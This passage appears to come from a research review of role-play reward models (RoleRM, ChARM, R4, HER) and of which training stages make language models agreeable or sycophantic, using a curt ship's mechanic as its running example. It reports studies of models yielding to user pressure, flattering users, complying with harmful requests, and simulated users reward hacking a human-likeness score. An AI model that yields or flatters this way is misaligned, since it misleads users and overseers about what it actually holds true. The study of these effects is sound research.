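The pair might still be kept if annotators judge helpfulness by how well a reply serves the story, since a good snub would then be helpful. It might also be kept if the rule applies only to the seven role-play abilities. The appendix defines those abilities but doesn't explain what helpfulness means for a fictional character, so it settles neither point. Of 1,000 initial pairs, 713 passed an automatic filter and only 172 passed the annotators. Ding and colleagues don't report how many failed because of helpfulness.

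If annotators followed the rule literally, the benchmark contains only pairs in which the more faithful reply is no worse by any other standard. A scorer that always chose the more helpful reply could do well on many of them. RoleRM's score of 80.3% is therefore good evidence that it can recognise a character, but weak evidence that it would choose the mechanic's curt reply over a kinder one.

### From rankings to RoleRM

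For RoleRM's training data, annotators instead ranked five replies for each turn from best to worst, so if both of the mechanic's replies were among the five, they had to rank one above the other.

Ding and colleagues turned about 35,000 annotated conversations into pairs of replies, in three different ways, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them with the Bradley-Terry formula. Comparing only neighbours in a ranking gives four pairs per ranking, and training on these didn't converge reliably. Comparing the best and worst replies with all the others gives seven, and comparing every reply with every other gives ten. Both worked better, especially after annotators had removed or rechecked uncertain rankings. The method doesn't measure how much better one reply is than another, so a small difference appears only indirectly, through a reply's place among the others.

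The annotators' guidelines give grounds for both choosing and rejecting the softened reply. The best reply should meet most of five criteria: showing empathy, advancing the story, revealing a personality that fits the profile, encouraging the user to continue, and responding to what the user wants. The softened reply arguably meets all but the one about personality. But the best reply must also avoid serious faults, including breaking the character's established traits without a reason in the story. An annotator who took that rule seriously would reject the softened reply at once.

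Halting the conversation is another serious fault. If all five replies are mediocre, annotators should choose the one most likely to keep it going. The mechanic's remark about the bilge pump would probably pass because a user can answer it, but a flat "No." might not. Annotators who follow the guidelines are therefore more likely to accept a character who is rude at length than one who is rude by saying very little.

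Ding and colleagues trained the final version of RoleRM on roughly 107,000 pairs of ordinary assistant preferences, alongside about 205,000 pairs from the rankings and 50,000 further role-play samples, and scores rose on all seven abilities. This suggests that assistant preferences don't always spoil a role-play reward, but it can't settle the question if the benchmark has few pairs in which helpfulness and fidelity conflict.

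### Who supplied the preferences

Other researchers have trained reward models for role-play, using labels from very different sources, and then used these models to train characters. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used its reward model to choose preference pairs for DPO, while *R4* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used theirs for reinforcement learning.

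| Reward model | Who labelled the pairs | What the labellers had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| ChARM | Experts, for 9,473 initial pairs | Definitions of two qualities, knowledge consistency and character attractiveness |
| R4 | Mostly a vote of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and CharacterRM, with people for disputed and difficult pairs | No published voting instructions |
| HER | A large language model, which experts checked on a sample | 51 principles that experts had edited |

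ChARM defines knowledge consistency as fitting the character's identity and background, and attractiveness as emotional expression, style and interactivity. Neither definition mentions temperament, so one expert might treat the mechanic's gruffness as part of her identity while another might mark it down as poor interaction.

R4's vote has a different weakness, because people reviewed a model-generated pair only when the three voters disagreed. If all three chose the softened reply, that label would enter the training data unchecked. This is a real risk, since two of the voters, GPT-4o and CharacterRM, scored only 66.9% and 56.3% on role consistency in RoleRMBench. About 10,000 of R4's 15,000 training pairs came from this process.

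HER's labels agreed with the experts' consensus 80.5% of the time, close to the 84% agreement between the two experts. Du and colleagues say the 80.5% figure comes from 50 held-out pairs, but 80.5% of 50 is not a whole number. The figure would fit the full sample of 200 pairs, which includes 150 used to refine the labelling prompt. The disagreements were mainly about subtle emotional expression and style, which is also how the mechanic's two replies differ.

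The origin of HER's principles is also unclear. A language model explained why one reply was better in each of about 316,000 pairs, and experts reduced its 36,373 different explanations to 51 principles. Du and colleagues call these pairs simulated, but they also describe learning from real preferences. Their ethics statement rules out any use of user data, yet an appendix describes feedback collected from a deployed product. Whether the preferences came from users matters for the mechanic because, if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, people who judge replies to their own messages reward agreement more strongly than outside annotators do.

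### When the reward model doubts a label

ChARM adds a second possible source of politeness, the habits of the reward model itself. Fang and colleagues build it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which can still write replies as well as score them. They use this ability to decide how hard to train on each pair. If *L*(*y*) is the model's SFT loss on a reply, the margin and the new loss are

$$M = L(y_l) - L(y_w), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - M\big)$$

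If the model rates the preferred reply as more natural than the rejected one, the margin is positive and training requires a larger gap between their scores. The margin is negative, and the required gap smaller, when the model rates the rejected reply as more natural. Fang and colleagues treat the label on such a pair as one that may be wrong.

Suppose an expert prefers the mechanic's curt reply, and the reward model already scores it one point above the softened one. Without a margin, training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27. If the SFT loss is 1.5 for the curt reply and 2.0 for the softened one, the margin is +0.5 and the strength rises to 0.38. If the model leans towards politeness and the losses are reversed, the margin is −0.5 and the strength falls to 0.18. The margin could therefore weaken the effect of the labels that would do most to correct a polite model. An SFT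 term in the training loss may reduce this problem by continuing to train the model to play characters.

The margin still helped a great deal overall. ChARM matched human labels on 69.4% of pairs for knowledge consistency and 68.2% for attractiveness, compared with 56.5% and 55.1% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so the reported gain of 13% is in percentage points. For characters absent from training, the ordinary model was barely better than guessing, at 50.8% and 52.0%, while ChARM reached 64.4% and 62.6%. Most of the improvement came from the margin and the SFT term, and the rest came from a method of adding unlabelled pairs, which Fang and colleagues call self-evolution.

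Self-evolution adds a pair directly when the score gap plus the margin is high. When the total is low, it makes the rejected reply worse so that the contrast is obvious. Suppose the mechanic's curt reply was chosen and the softened one rejected, but the model favoured the softened one. The method would rewrite the softened reply to be plainly bad. The model would then learn to reject bad writing, but it would lose the example that showed why softening the reply was wrong.

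The published example of such rewriting features Doraemon, the robot cat from the Japanese comic. His friend Nobita begs for a gadget before an exam. Doraemon grumbles and lends it to him in the chosen reply, and angrily refuses in the rejected one. The label is reasonable, since Doraemon often gives in. To make the rejected reply worse, the method changes it to "I'm not helping you this time." In another version, it removes his angry stamping and leaves the refusal. Both rewrites train the reward model to score bare refusals low. That may suit Doraemon, but applying the same standard to the mechanic would make her portrayal worse.

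### Giving the scorer more to go on

A scorer may also rate the softened reply higher because it has too little information about the character to detect what is wrong with the reply. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested existing scorers on two main characters, Harry Potter and Lu Mingfei from the Chinese novel series *Dragon Raja*, and on four minor ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, CharacterRM's consistency with human judgements was 0.87 for the main characters and 0.61 for the minor ones. For a reasoning model, the figures were 0.54 and 0.40. Adding background material about the character raised CharacterRM's consistency from 0.70 to 0.79 and the reasoning model's from 0.40 to 0.59.

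This is discouraging for scoring the mechanic's replies, because the mechanic isn't a character from a novel that a scorer could have learned about. Without that background, a scorer may fall back on general ideas of a good reply.

While comparing two replies, R4's reward model can search information that GPT-4o extracted from the novels, including the characters' traits, emotions and motives. It reasons about what it finds, then chooses the reply it judges better. In training, it receives a point for the right choice and small bonuses for correct format and for reasoning that supports the verdict. On 1,000 difficult pairs that people had labelled, it chose correctly 87.0% of the time, compared with 82.4% without retrieval and 76.3% without reasoning.

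HER instead has the reward model write new principles for each scene, compare the two replies on each principle, and give a verdict. For the mechanic, one principle might be that she should resist advice from someone who has never worked in an engine room. Du and colleagues tested this on 4,739 pairs with expert labels. The reward model agreed with the experts 60.0% of the time with fixed general principles and 86.0% of the time with principles for the particular scene. Comparing the replies side by side and reasoning about them raised agreement to 93.0%.

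This result is the most encouraging one for disagreeable characters. The judges in RoleRMBench used the same general list of criteria for every character, and they might do much better with a list written for the mechanic. But 93% may be too high, since the trained HER reward model was right 74.0% of the time on a separate test of 800 comparisons.

A scorer also has to weigh each principle separately. The softened reply is warmer and the curt one more faithful, so a careful comparison should give a mixed verdict, with each reply preferred on some principles. Du and colleagues found that their reward model tended to shift during training towards preferring one reply on every principle, and the share of mixed verdicts fell from 18.0% to 6.2%. With a more balanced set of examples, the share stayed at about 70%, and accuracy was four points higher. A scorer that bases every judgement on one overall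 impression could treat the mechanic's warmth as evidence that she is in character.

HER could also help because it includes characters' private thoughts in the reply that the reward model scores. Sharma and colleagues' reward model scored a bare correction much lower than one with an explanation. The mechanic would never explain herself aloud, but she could think "She means well. I'm still not going" before saying that her shoulder is fine. This would give the reward model her reason while keeping what she says to the user curt. Du and colleagues haven't tested whether visible thoughts raise the scores of such replies.

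### What the trained characters gained

The results for ChARM don't show the rise in characters' average empathy that training should have produced if these reward models favoured warmth regardless of the character. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's empathy score on Fang and colleagues' own benchmark stayed at 4.00 out of 5 in Chinese and fell from 3.90 to 3.65 in English. Its score for behaving like the character rose from 3.85 to 3.99 in Chinese and from 3.92 to 4.22 in English.

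In one example, Fang and colleagues preferred a curt reply to an earnest one, partly for its tone. A user tells Toshiro Hitsugaya, a stern young captain from the comic *Bleach*, that he hasn't mastered his most powerful technique. In the larger ChARM-trained model's response, he replies, "Hmph... That's my business." In GPT-4o's, he explains earnestly that he will keep training so as not to disappoint his companions. Fang and colleagues chose the example themselves, but it shows that a reward model with "attractiveness" as one of its aims doesn't have to make a stern character gentle.

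The same benchmark can still require a proud character to be agreeable. In another example, Tyrion Lannister mocks his rival Daenerys Targaryen, the queen from *Game of Thrones*, for her long list of titles. The scoring criteria require her reply to show a ruler's authority, but also the approachability of an ally.

With R4, the 32-billion-parameter model's CharacterEval scores, converted to a 100-point scale, rose by 24.0 points for the character's behaviour, 18.2 for manner of speech and 5.4 for empathy. CharacterRM is part of this benchmark, and its votes also helped determine R4's training labels, so the test may not be fully independent. However, when Wang, Wei and colleagues used CharacterRM alone as the reward, average character consistency was 46.9, below the untrained model's 53.4. Copying CharacterRM's preferences therefore seems unlikely to explain R4's 64.6. In a separate comparison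 of 500 dialogues, human annotators ranked R4 first in 68.2% of cases, ahead of GPT-4o and an older role-play model.

HER reports improvements of 30.26 percentage points on CoSER's test and 14.97 points on a benchmark from the company MiniMax. Most of the CoSER gain came from SFT, before the reward model was used, so these results are weaker evidence about the reward model than they seem.

| Measure (0–100) | Qwen3-32B | HER after SFT | HER after reinforcement learning |
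|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER, average | 22.9 | 50.9 | 53.1 |
| CoSER, character fidelity | 15.5 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| MiniMax, overall | 50.8 | 58.4 | 65.7 |
| MiniMax, staying in character | 29.8 | 69.4 | 69.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised character fidelity by 3.0 points on CoSER but did not raise the score for staying in character on MiniMax's benchmark. The MiniMax benchmark also deducts points when a character ignores the user or unreasonably deflects intimacy. The mechanic deflects nearly everyone, so a judge that fails to take her character into account would penalise her for faithful replies.

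### The same replies under a different profile

None of these four studies reports comparing how scorers perform on pleasant and unpleasant characters. Wang, Wei and colleagues came closest by accident, because one of their four minor characters was Severus Snape, the bitter and sarcastic teacher from *Harry Potter*. But they combined his 100 pairs with those of the other three, including the gentle Luna Lovegood, so the published figures don't show whether scorers had more trouble with him.

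A simple test would have the scorer compare the mechanic's curt and softened replies twice, once with her own profile and once with that of a warm colleague who welcomes advice. A scorer that measures fidelity should choose the curt reply for the mechanic and the softened one for the colleague, while one that only rewards warmth will choose the softened reply both times.

Accuracy for gruff and warm characters would need to be reported separately. Suppose a scorer is right 50% of the time for gruff characters and 90% for warm ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 70%, about the same as the best general reward model's score for role consistency, even though it does no better than chance when the faithful reply is unpleasant.

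BIG5-CHAT pairs agreeable and disagreeable replies to the same opening line, so it already has much of the material for the test. But many of its disagreeable replies are openly hostile and would be easy to match to a hostile profile, so the test would also need closer pairs, such as the mechanic's curt reply and her grudging "I'll think about it. Don't fuss."

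## Which stage of training makes models agreeable

Most role-play models are built on assistants that go through SFT on polite, helpful replies before any preference training. If that earlier stage already makes a model agreeable, choosing SFT over reinforcement learning to avoid a biased scorer will not by itself prevent agreeableness.

### The TRAIT test

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) provides the early evidence. It introduces TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five traits and three hostile ones (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Each question describes a situation and offers four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it favours a "high" response, so random guessing would score about 50%.

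The researchers tested three versions of one model to separate the effects of each training stage: Llama 2 7B, which had only pretraining; Tulu 2 SFT, which was also trained on instruction data; and Tulu 2 DPO, which was then trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs. Agreeableness rose from 51.8 to 74.7 with SFT and then only to 75.3 with DPO. Psychopathy fell from 56.6 to 6.8 and then to 5.4.

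Lee and colleagues attribute this to the make-up of the data. They trained a classifier to label examples as high or low in each trait. For seven of the eight traits, including agreeableness, the model shifted toward whichever level was more common in the SFT data. In UltraFeedback, the chosen and rejected replies hardly differed in these traits, so the model had almost nothing to learn about personality from DPO.

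The explanation predicts the direction of the changes much better than their size. Machiavellianism fell by 35.4 points after SFT on data with an imbalance of about 0.01 percentage points, while openness fell by 8.2 points despite an imbalance of 31 percentage points.

The jump in agreeableness may also be partly an artefact. Llama 2 started close to 50, the score for guessing, and a pretrained model that struggles with multiple-choice questions would tend to score near that on any trait. SFT could then raise the score by teaching the model to answer multiple-choice questions properly. Mistral 7B, which Lee and colleagues report in an appendix, started much higher. Averaged over three wordings of the prompt, SFT barely changed its agreeableness (73.8 before, 73.7 after), and DPO lowered it to 67.2. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also reports higher agreeableness after alignment training,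 but it compares models only before and after the whole process.

A model with a high default agreeableness score can still play someone disagreeable. GPT-4 averaged 85.5 for agreeableness on TRAIT, but 0.1 when the prompt asked for low agreeableness. The chat version of Llama 2 7B fell only from 76.2 to 35.3. The default probably matters most for small models and in long conversations, where the profile has less influence.

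### Preference pairs without a contrast

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the positions Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models take on political and moral questions. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction set, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

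Preference training on UltraFeedback generally changed the model's positions less. On three topics, DPO moved the probability of any stance by at most 0.13, although PPO moved one by 0.20. The chosen and rejected replies in UltraFeedback express nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of replies that clearly differed in values, preference training did change the model's positions.

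DPO's small effect in TRAIT therefore reflects the UltraFeedback data more than DPO itself. In BIG5-CHAT, where the two replies in each pair differed sharply in agreeableness, DPO made a small model markedly more disagreeable. DPO on pairs chosen for general helpfulness might leave the mechanic much as she was after SFT, but pairs that contrast her curt reply with the softened one could still change her.

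### Repeating the comparison on newer models

Yang and colleagues repeated the stage-by-stage comparison on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released the intermediate versions and most of the training data. They measured sycophancy in three ways. The factual test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test gives the model a description of a user's beliefs and has it choose between two positions, so 50% would be neutral. The social test uses requests for advice and counts replies that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

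| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
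| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The social test is the most relevant to the mechanic, whose softened reply, unlike the curt one, validates the user. On this test, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between pretraining and the end of SFT, while preference training changed them by no more than 4 points. Across all nine comparisons, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average.

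Yang and colleagues also point out that the SFT models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. This figure understates the importance of preference training, because even the pretrained models scored above 70% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points on that test between pretraining and the end of DPO, and DPO accounted for 7.2 of them, more than a third. The largest late increase, 11.7 points, came during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are meant to depend on checkable answers rather than anyone's taste.

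Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, cover far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development. They give the model a short moral scenario, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and a prewritten verdict presented as its own earlier answer. The user then disagrees. They measure how much more often the model abandons the verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark.

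In most model lines, models already yielded to the user's opinion before post-training (SFT and everything after it). During post-training, this effect rose or fell by a median of 0.11 on a scale where 1 means the user's opinion always changed the verdict. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of when developers added instruction data to late pretraining. A "pretrained" model may therefore already have learned from assistant-style text.

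Preference training mattered more for which questions a model yielded on. For the instruction-following version of OLMo 3 7B, knowing how the SFT checkpoint responded to pressure removed 53% of the remaining error in predicting the final model's pattern of yielding across questions, while knowing how the DPO checkpoint responded removed 92%. A later checkpoint should resemble the final model more, but the gap is large. A model playing a mechanic could therefore yield equally often before and after DPO, but start yielding on a question about the doctor instead of one about the weather.

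### Agreeable examples written by preference-trained models

The training data help explain why SFT has so much influence. Yang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on agreeing and disagreeing answers and used the difference to score training examples for sycophancy. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring data sets for each model were all SFT sets.

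Data sets built around personas tended to score higher than others. Their high-scoring examples often include named people and words such as "glad" and "pleased". So a developer can't assume that a data set will keep a character from becoming agreeable just because it contains characters.

Preference training may still contribute to agreeableness. In all three model families, the chosen replies in the preference data scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones. Stronger models that had already been through preference training also wrote much of the SFT data, so SFT may be passing on agreeableness that those models learned from preference training.

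An experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this route more plausible. They trained models to share the opinions of one demographic group, such as Democrats, and then used them to teach smaller models. The smaller models picked up the preference even when the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions. If manners spread the same way, an assistant model could make the mechanic a little more accommodating even through dialogue that looks neutral.

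### Warm replies and blunt users

The studies of released models can't isolate the effect of SFT data, because each training stage changes many things at once. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* varies only the data. It measures how many of 300 harmful requests a model answers, a narrow but useful test of whether the model goes along with the user.

The first experiment trained four small models on 1,431 examples from each of several sources. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of warm conversations, raised the share of harmful requests answered from 40% to 75% for Qwen2.5, from 60% to 88% for Mistral and from 37% to 59% for SmolLM3, but lowered it from 94% to 90% for Llama 3.1. Training on conversations with low-agreeableness users lowered the share for all four models, to between 34% and 51%.

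In this study, "low agreeableness" describes the users. In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote one set of ordinary chatbot conversations to make the user's messages blunt and sceptical, the assistant's replies warm, or both. When it rewrote both, the replies also had to calm the conversation down.

| Training data | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
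| Warm replies, original users | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Original replies, blunt users | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| Warm, calming replies, blunt users | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

Adding blunt users and calming replies made every model give in less often than training on warm replies alone, though SmolLM3 and Qwen still gave in slightly more often than before training. The models still wrote more warmly than before training, so a model can be warm in tone without giving in more often. The mechanic also needs the opposite of a warm tone, and none of this data was designed to teach that.

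The third row of the table is the most interesting for role-play. The assistant's replies were unchanged, yet every model complied less after training on them. SFT trains a model to produce a reply given the messages before it, so the same helpful answer may teach something different when it follows a hostile message. A role-play data set with only courteous visitors would leave out many of the situations that show how the mechanic resists pressure.

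These results show that SFT can change how readily a model goes along with a user, without any preference labels or reward. They are weaker evidence about agreeableness as a trait, because the researchers counted a harmful request as refused only if the reply contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If the mechanic answered a request for help with a fraud by saying "Clear off", her reply would count as compliance.

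### Conflict avoidance and flattery

The kind of agreeableness a model has learned also matters. Jain and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations involving social pressure, using four different instructions. One told the model to agree out of warmth, another to win approval and a third to avoid conflict, while the fourth was neutral. They then checked which of the three kinds of agreement the neutral version most resembled.

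The neutral version was closest to conflict avoidance in 84.7% of cases when measured by its internal activity, but closest to approval-seeking in 54.2% when measured by its text. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model's default is closer to avoiding conflict than to seeking approval, although it reads as friendly. If they are right, penalising flattery might stop the mechanic from thanking people but leave her saying "Maybe you've got a point" to every piece of advice.

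A simpler explanation for the 84.7% is that the conflict-avoiding persona is cautious and hedged, so its prompt may change the model's activity the least. The finding also comes from one finished model. Jain and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback entrenches the habit, but they didn't test the model before that stage, so they can't say when the habit appeared.

### Whether a trained character lasts

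A developer who gets the mechanic right may still want to train the model further, for example to improve its memory or make it safer. Liu and colleagues tested how well an earlier preference persists through such training. They used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, from almost entirely Republican answers to almost entirely Democratic ones, then trained each copy again on various mixtures of opinions.

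A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to neutral. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones returned to neutral only when a clear majority of the training answers opposed their views. GRPO never brought some copies back to neutral, whatever the mixture. These results come from multiple-choice survey answers, so they may not carry over to a character's manner. But they suggest that general assistant SFT would be the riskiest further training for a model already trained to play the mechanic, and that SFT on the right dialogue may be the most dependable way to remove politeness that a model already has.

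Reinforcement learning can still weaken a preference. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to favour America and to prefer certain cheeses. Further reinforcement learning often weakened the preference for America, even when the reward still favoured the trained rules, while the preference for cheeses mostly survived. The experiment covers only one model, and it is unclear why one preference lasted better. The mechanic might likewise keep talking about bilge pumps but lose her distrust of advice, and a quick check of her vocabulary wouldn't reveal the loss.

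### Choosing a starting model and data

These results favour starting from a pretrained model where possible, as Li, Lang and colleagues did before applying GRPO. This avoids most of the rise in validation and indirectness that Yang and colleagues measured. However, pretrained models already side with the user on opinions, and developers have to teach them to follow a profile from scratch. A developer without enough role-play data for that may do better with an assistant model and a substantial round of SFT on character dialogue.

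The source of the dialogue then matters more than the name of the training method, which strengthens the case for human-written scenes. These scenes should include rude and sceptical visitors as well as kind ones. Mixing in general assistant data, as Wang, Wang and colleagues did for CoSER, probably brings back some of the politeness that the character dialogue removes.

It would also make sense to do character training last, or to repeat some of it after any later stage. Either way, the developer should test the mechanic again on individual topics, because her average rate of agreement could stay the same while she becomes willing to see the doctor.

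## Whether trained characters hold their ground in conversation

A character holds its ground if it keeps a view that fits its profile when nobody has given it a good reason to give up that view. General quality scores can miss failures to do this. A model playing a mechanic who refuses to see doctors could talk convincingly about engines for nine turns, agree without good reason to see a doctor in the tenth, and still score well on average. Researchers have tested responses to opposition more directly, but mostly in models prompted, rather than trained, to play a character, or in assistants with no character to play. The evidence about trained characters is therefore largely indirect.

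### Heroes, egoists and villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test called Moral RolePlay from CoSER's book scenes. They chose 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and prompted 18 model versions from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6, to play them.

| Level | Kind of character | Mean fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons | 3.21 |
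| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop by far, 0.43, comes where characters become self-serving. The pattern was the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing one. Reasoning before the reply didn't help either. In the seven models where reasoning could be switched on and off, villains averaged 2.57 with it and 2.59 without.

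A language-model judge lists every inconsistency in a portrayal and gives each a severity from 1 to 5. If *D* is the sum of these deductions, *D_m* the largest of them and *T* the number of times the character speaks, the score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats at each other, and the judge deducted 5 points and 3 points from Maeve. If she spoke ten times, her score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 1.5, or 2.0. GLM-4.6 kept her sly and received a single 4-point deduction, which would give her 4.1 over the same number of turns. The final 1.5 is a bonus for turns spoken, meant to be fair to long scenes, which give a character more chances to slip. However, four extra turns cancel out a one-point deduction, and a character who leaves a scene early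 earns less of this bonus, even if leaving is what she would do.

Claude made Maeve shallowly aggressive rather than too nice. Yi and colleagues describe this as a common failure, and it resembles the stock arrogance that assistant models gave Cersei Lannister. The characters with the heaviest penalties were mostly schemers, such as Kate in *East of Eden*. Some openly bad-tempered characters, including Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, were among the easiest villains to play. That is mildly encouraging for the mechanic, who shows her temper openly. She isn't selfish or malicious, so she would probably count as flawed but good, and the models played such characters nearly as well as heroes.

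Yi and colleagues blame safety alignment, noting that Claude models rank high as general chatbots but only 10th to 16th of 18 when playing villains. However, they never compared a model before and after alignment, and the 18 versions also differ in size, training data and developer. The two lowest villain scores went to Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, not to Claude. The penalties for individual traits don't follow a simple moral order either. Loyal heroes had an average penalty of 3.43, slightly more than the 3.39 for manipulative villains. The rarity of villains, who made up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the full collection, is another possible cause, but it can't explain the drop for egoists, who were more common than paragons. Alignment remains a plausible cause, but this experiment can't isolate its effect.

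### Personas that disagree more than the assistant

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether models agree with a user while playing a persona. They wrote 275 short personas, from an asset-stripping investor to a therapist for victims of domestic abuse, and had 13 small models play each one. In each of 4,950 prompts, a user stated a debatable opinion, such as that schools should abolish grades, and asked whether the persona agreed. Each model also rated the personas' agreeableness on a 40-item questionnaire.

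In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation reached 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the same nine models, however, the average persona agreed less than the model did as an ordinary assistant. The table shows six of the 13 models, on a scale from 0 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees).

| Model | Assistant, no persona | All personas | More agreeable half | Less agreeable half |
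|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

This is some of the best evidence that a role can override the assistant default, at least in a first reply. With Llama, even the more agreeable personas agreed far less than the assistant. That could also be a failure of fidelity, because a meek clerk who contradicts nearly everyone is out of character.

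The scoring makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. Models had to begin their answers with "agree", "disagree" or a partial version of either, and a program looked for those words. Both partial answers scored 0.5, so a model that partially disagreed every time would count as more sycophantic than Llama's assistant, which scored 0.36. Because assistants often hedge, a persona that takes sides would lower the score without reducing flattery. The program also can't distinguish flattery from sincere agreement. A hard-nosed investor persona may agree that colleagues discuss their mental health to get attention because that view fits the character.

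Shah and colleagues combine the change from the assistant's score with the persona's agreeableness in what they call the trait-truthfulness gap. If *S_p* is the persona's agreement score, *S_base* the assistant's and *A_p* the persona's agreeableness from 0 to 1, the gap is

$$\text{TTG}_p = (S_p - S_{\text{base}})(1 + A_p)$$

The raw scores are easier to trust because, when agreement falls, this formula gives more agreeable personas a larger improvement for the same change. A drop of 0.2 becomes −0.38 for a persona with an agreeableness of 0.9 and −0.22 for one with 0.1.

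The paper also has reporting errors. The abstract gives a largest effect size of 2.33, for SmolLM3, but the tables list 0.46 for SmolLM3 and a largest effect of 1.28, for OLMo 3. Shah and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for a check of the scoring against human labels, but the appendix contains only the scoring rules. These errors don't change the direction of the results. The test also ends after one reply, so the user never asks a second time.

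### Simulated users who cooperate too much

Simulated users have to react over several turns, and researchers can compare them with real people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) argues that simulated users are too cooperative, like the simulated patients who recover after one kind sentence. It tries to fix this with better prompts, without training the simulator. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates instructions for the users, such as revealing one detail at a time or doubting what the service agent says. The search keeps programs whose users resemble real ones on 19 measures of wording and behaviour.

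In retail conversations, annotators judged 80.4% of the resulting simulated users to be human, compared with 80.0% of real users and 46.5% of default simulated users. A service agent trained partly on conversations with the resulting users completed 36.4% of tasks with live customers, while an agent trained only with default simulated users completed 29.5%.

The results are less clear for pushback. One group of measures covers how simulated users ask for clarification and how often they push back. In retail, the new prompts raised similarity to real people on these measures from the default users' 35.7% to 70.4%, but in open-ended chats from WildChat it fell slightly, from 36.7% to 35.2%. Yet a classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones rated the new WildChat users 0.99 for human-likeness, the same as real people. The search partly optimised for this rating, so the score looks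 like reward hacking, with simulated users sounding human without objecting when a human would.

### Reacting to the facts instead of to disagreement

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares objections from real and simulated users. Huang took 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message. Another model judged whether each message, real or simulated, pushed back.

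Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna did so 27.1% of the time in both cases. To compare them, Huang defines a stance gap:

$$\Delta = P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{challenge}) - P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{endorsement}), \qquad D = \Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}$$

Δ is about 0.12 for real users and 0 for Luna, so *D* is −0.12. Raising both probabilities by the same amount would make a simulator more argumentative without changing Δ. Overall, Luna was more argumentative than real users, so "too cooperative" is the wrong description of its fault.

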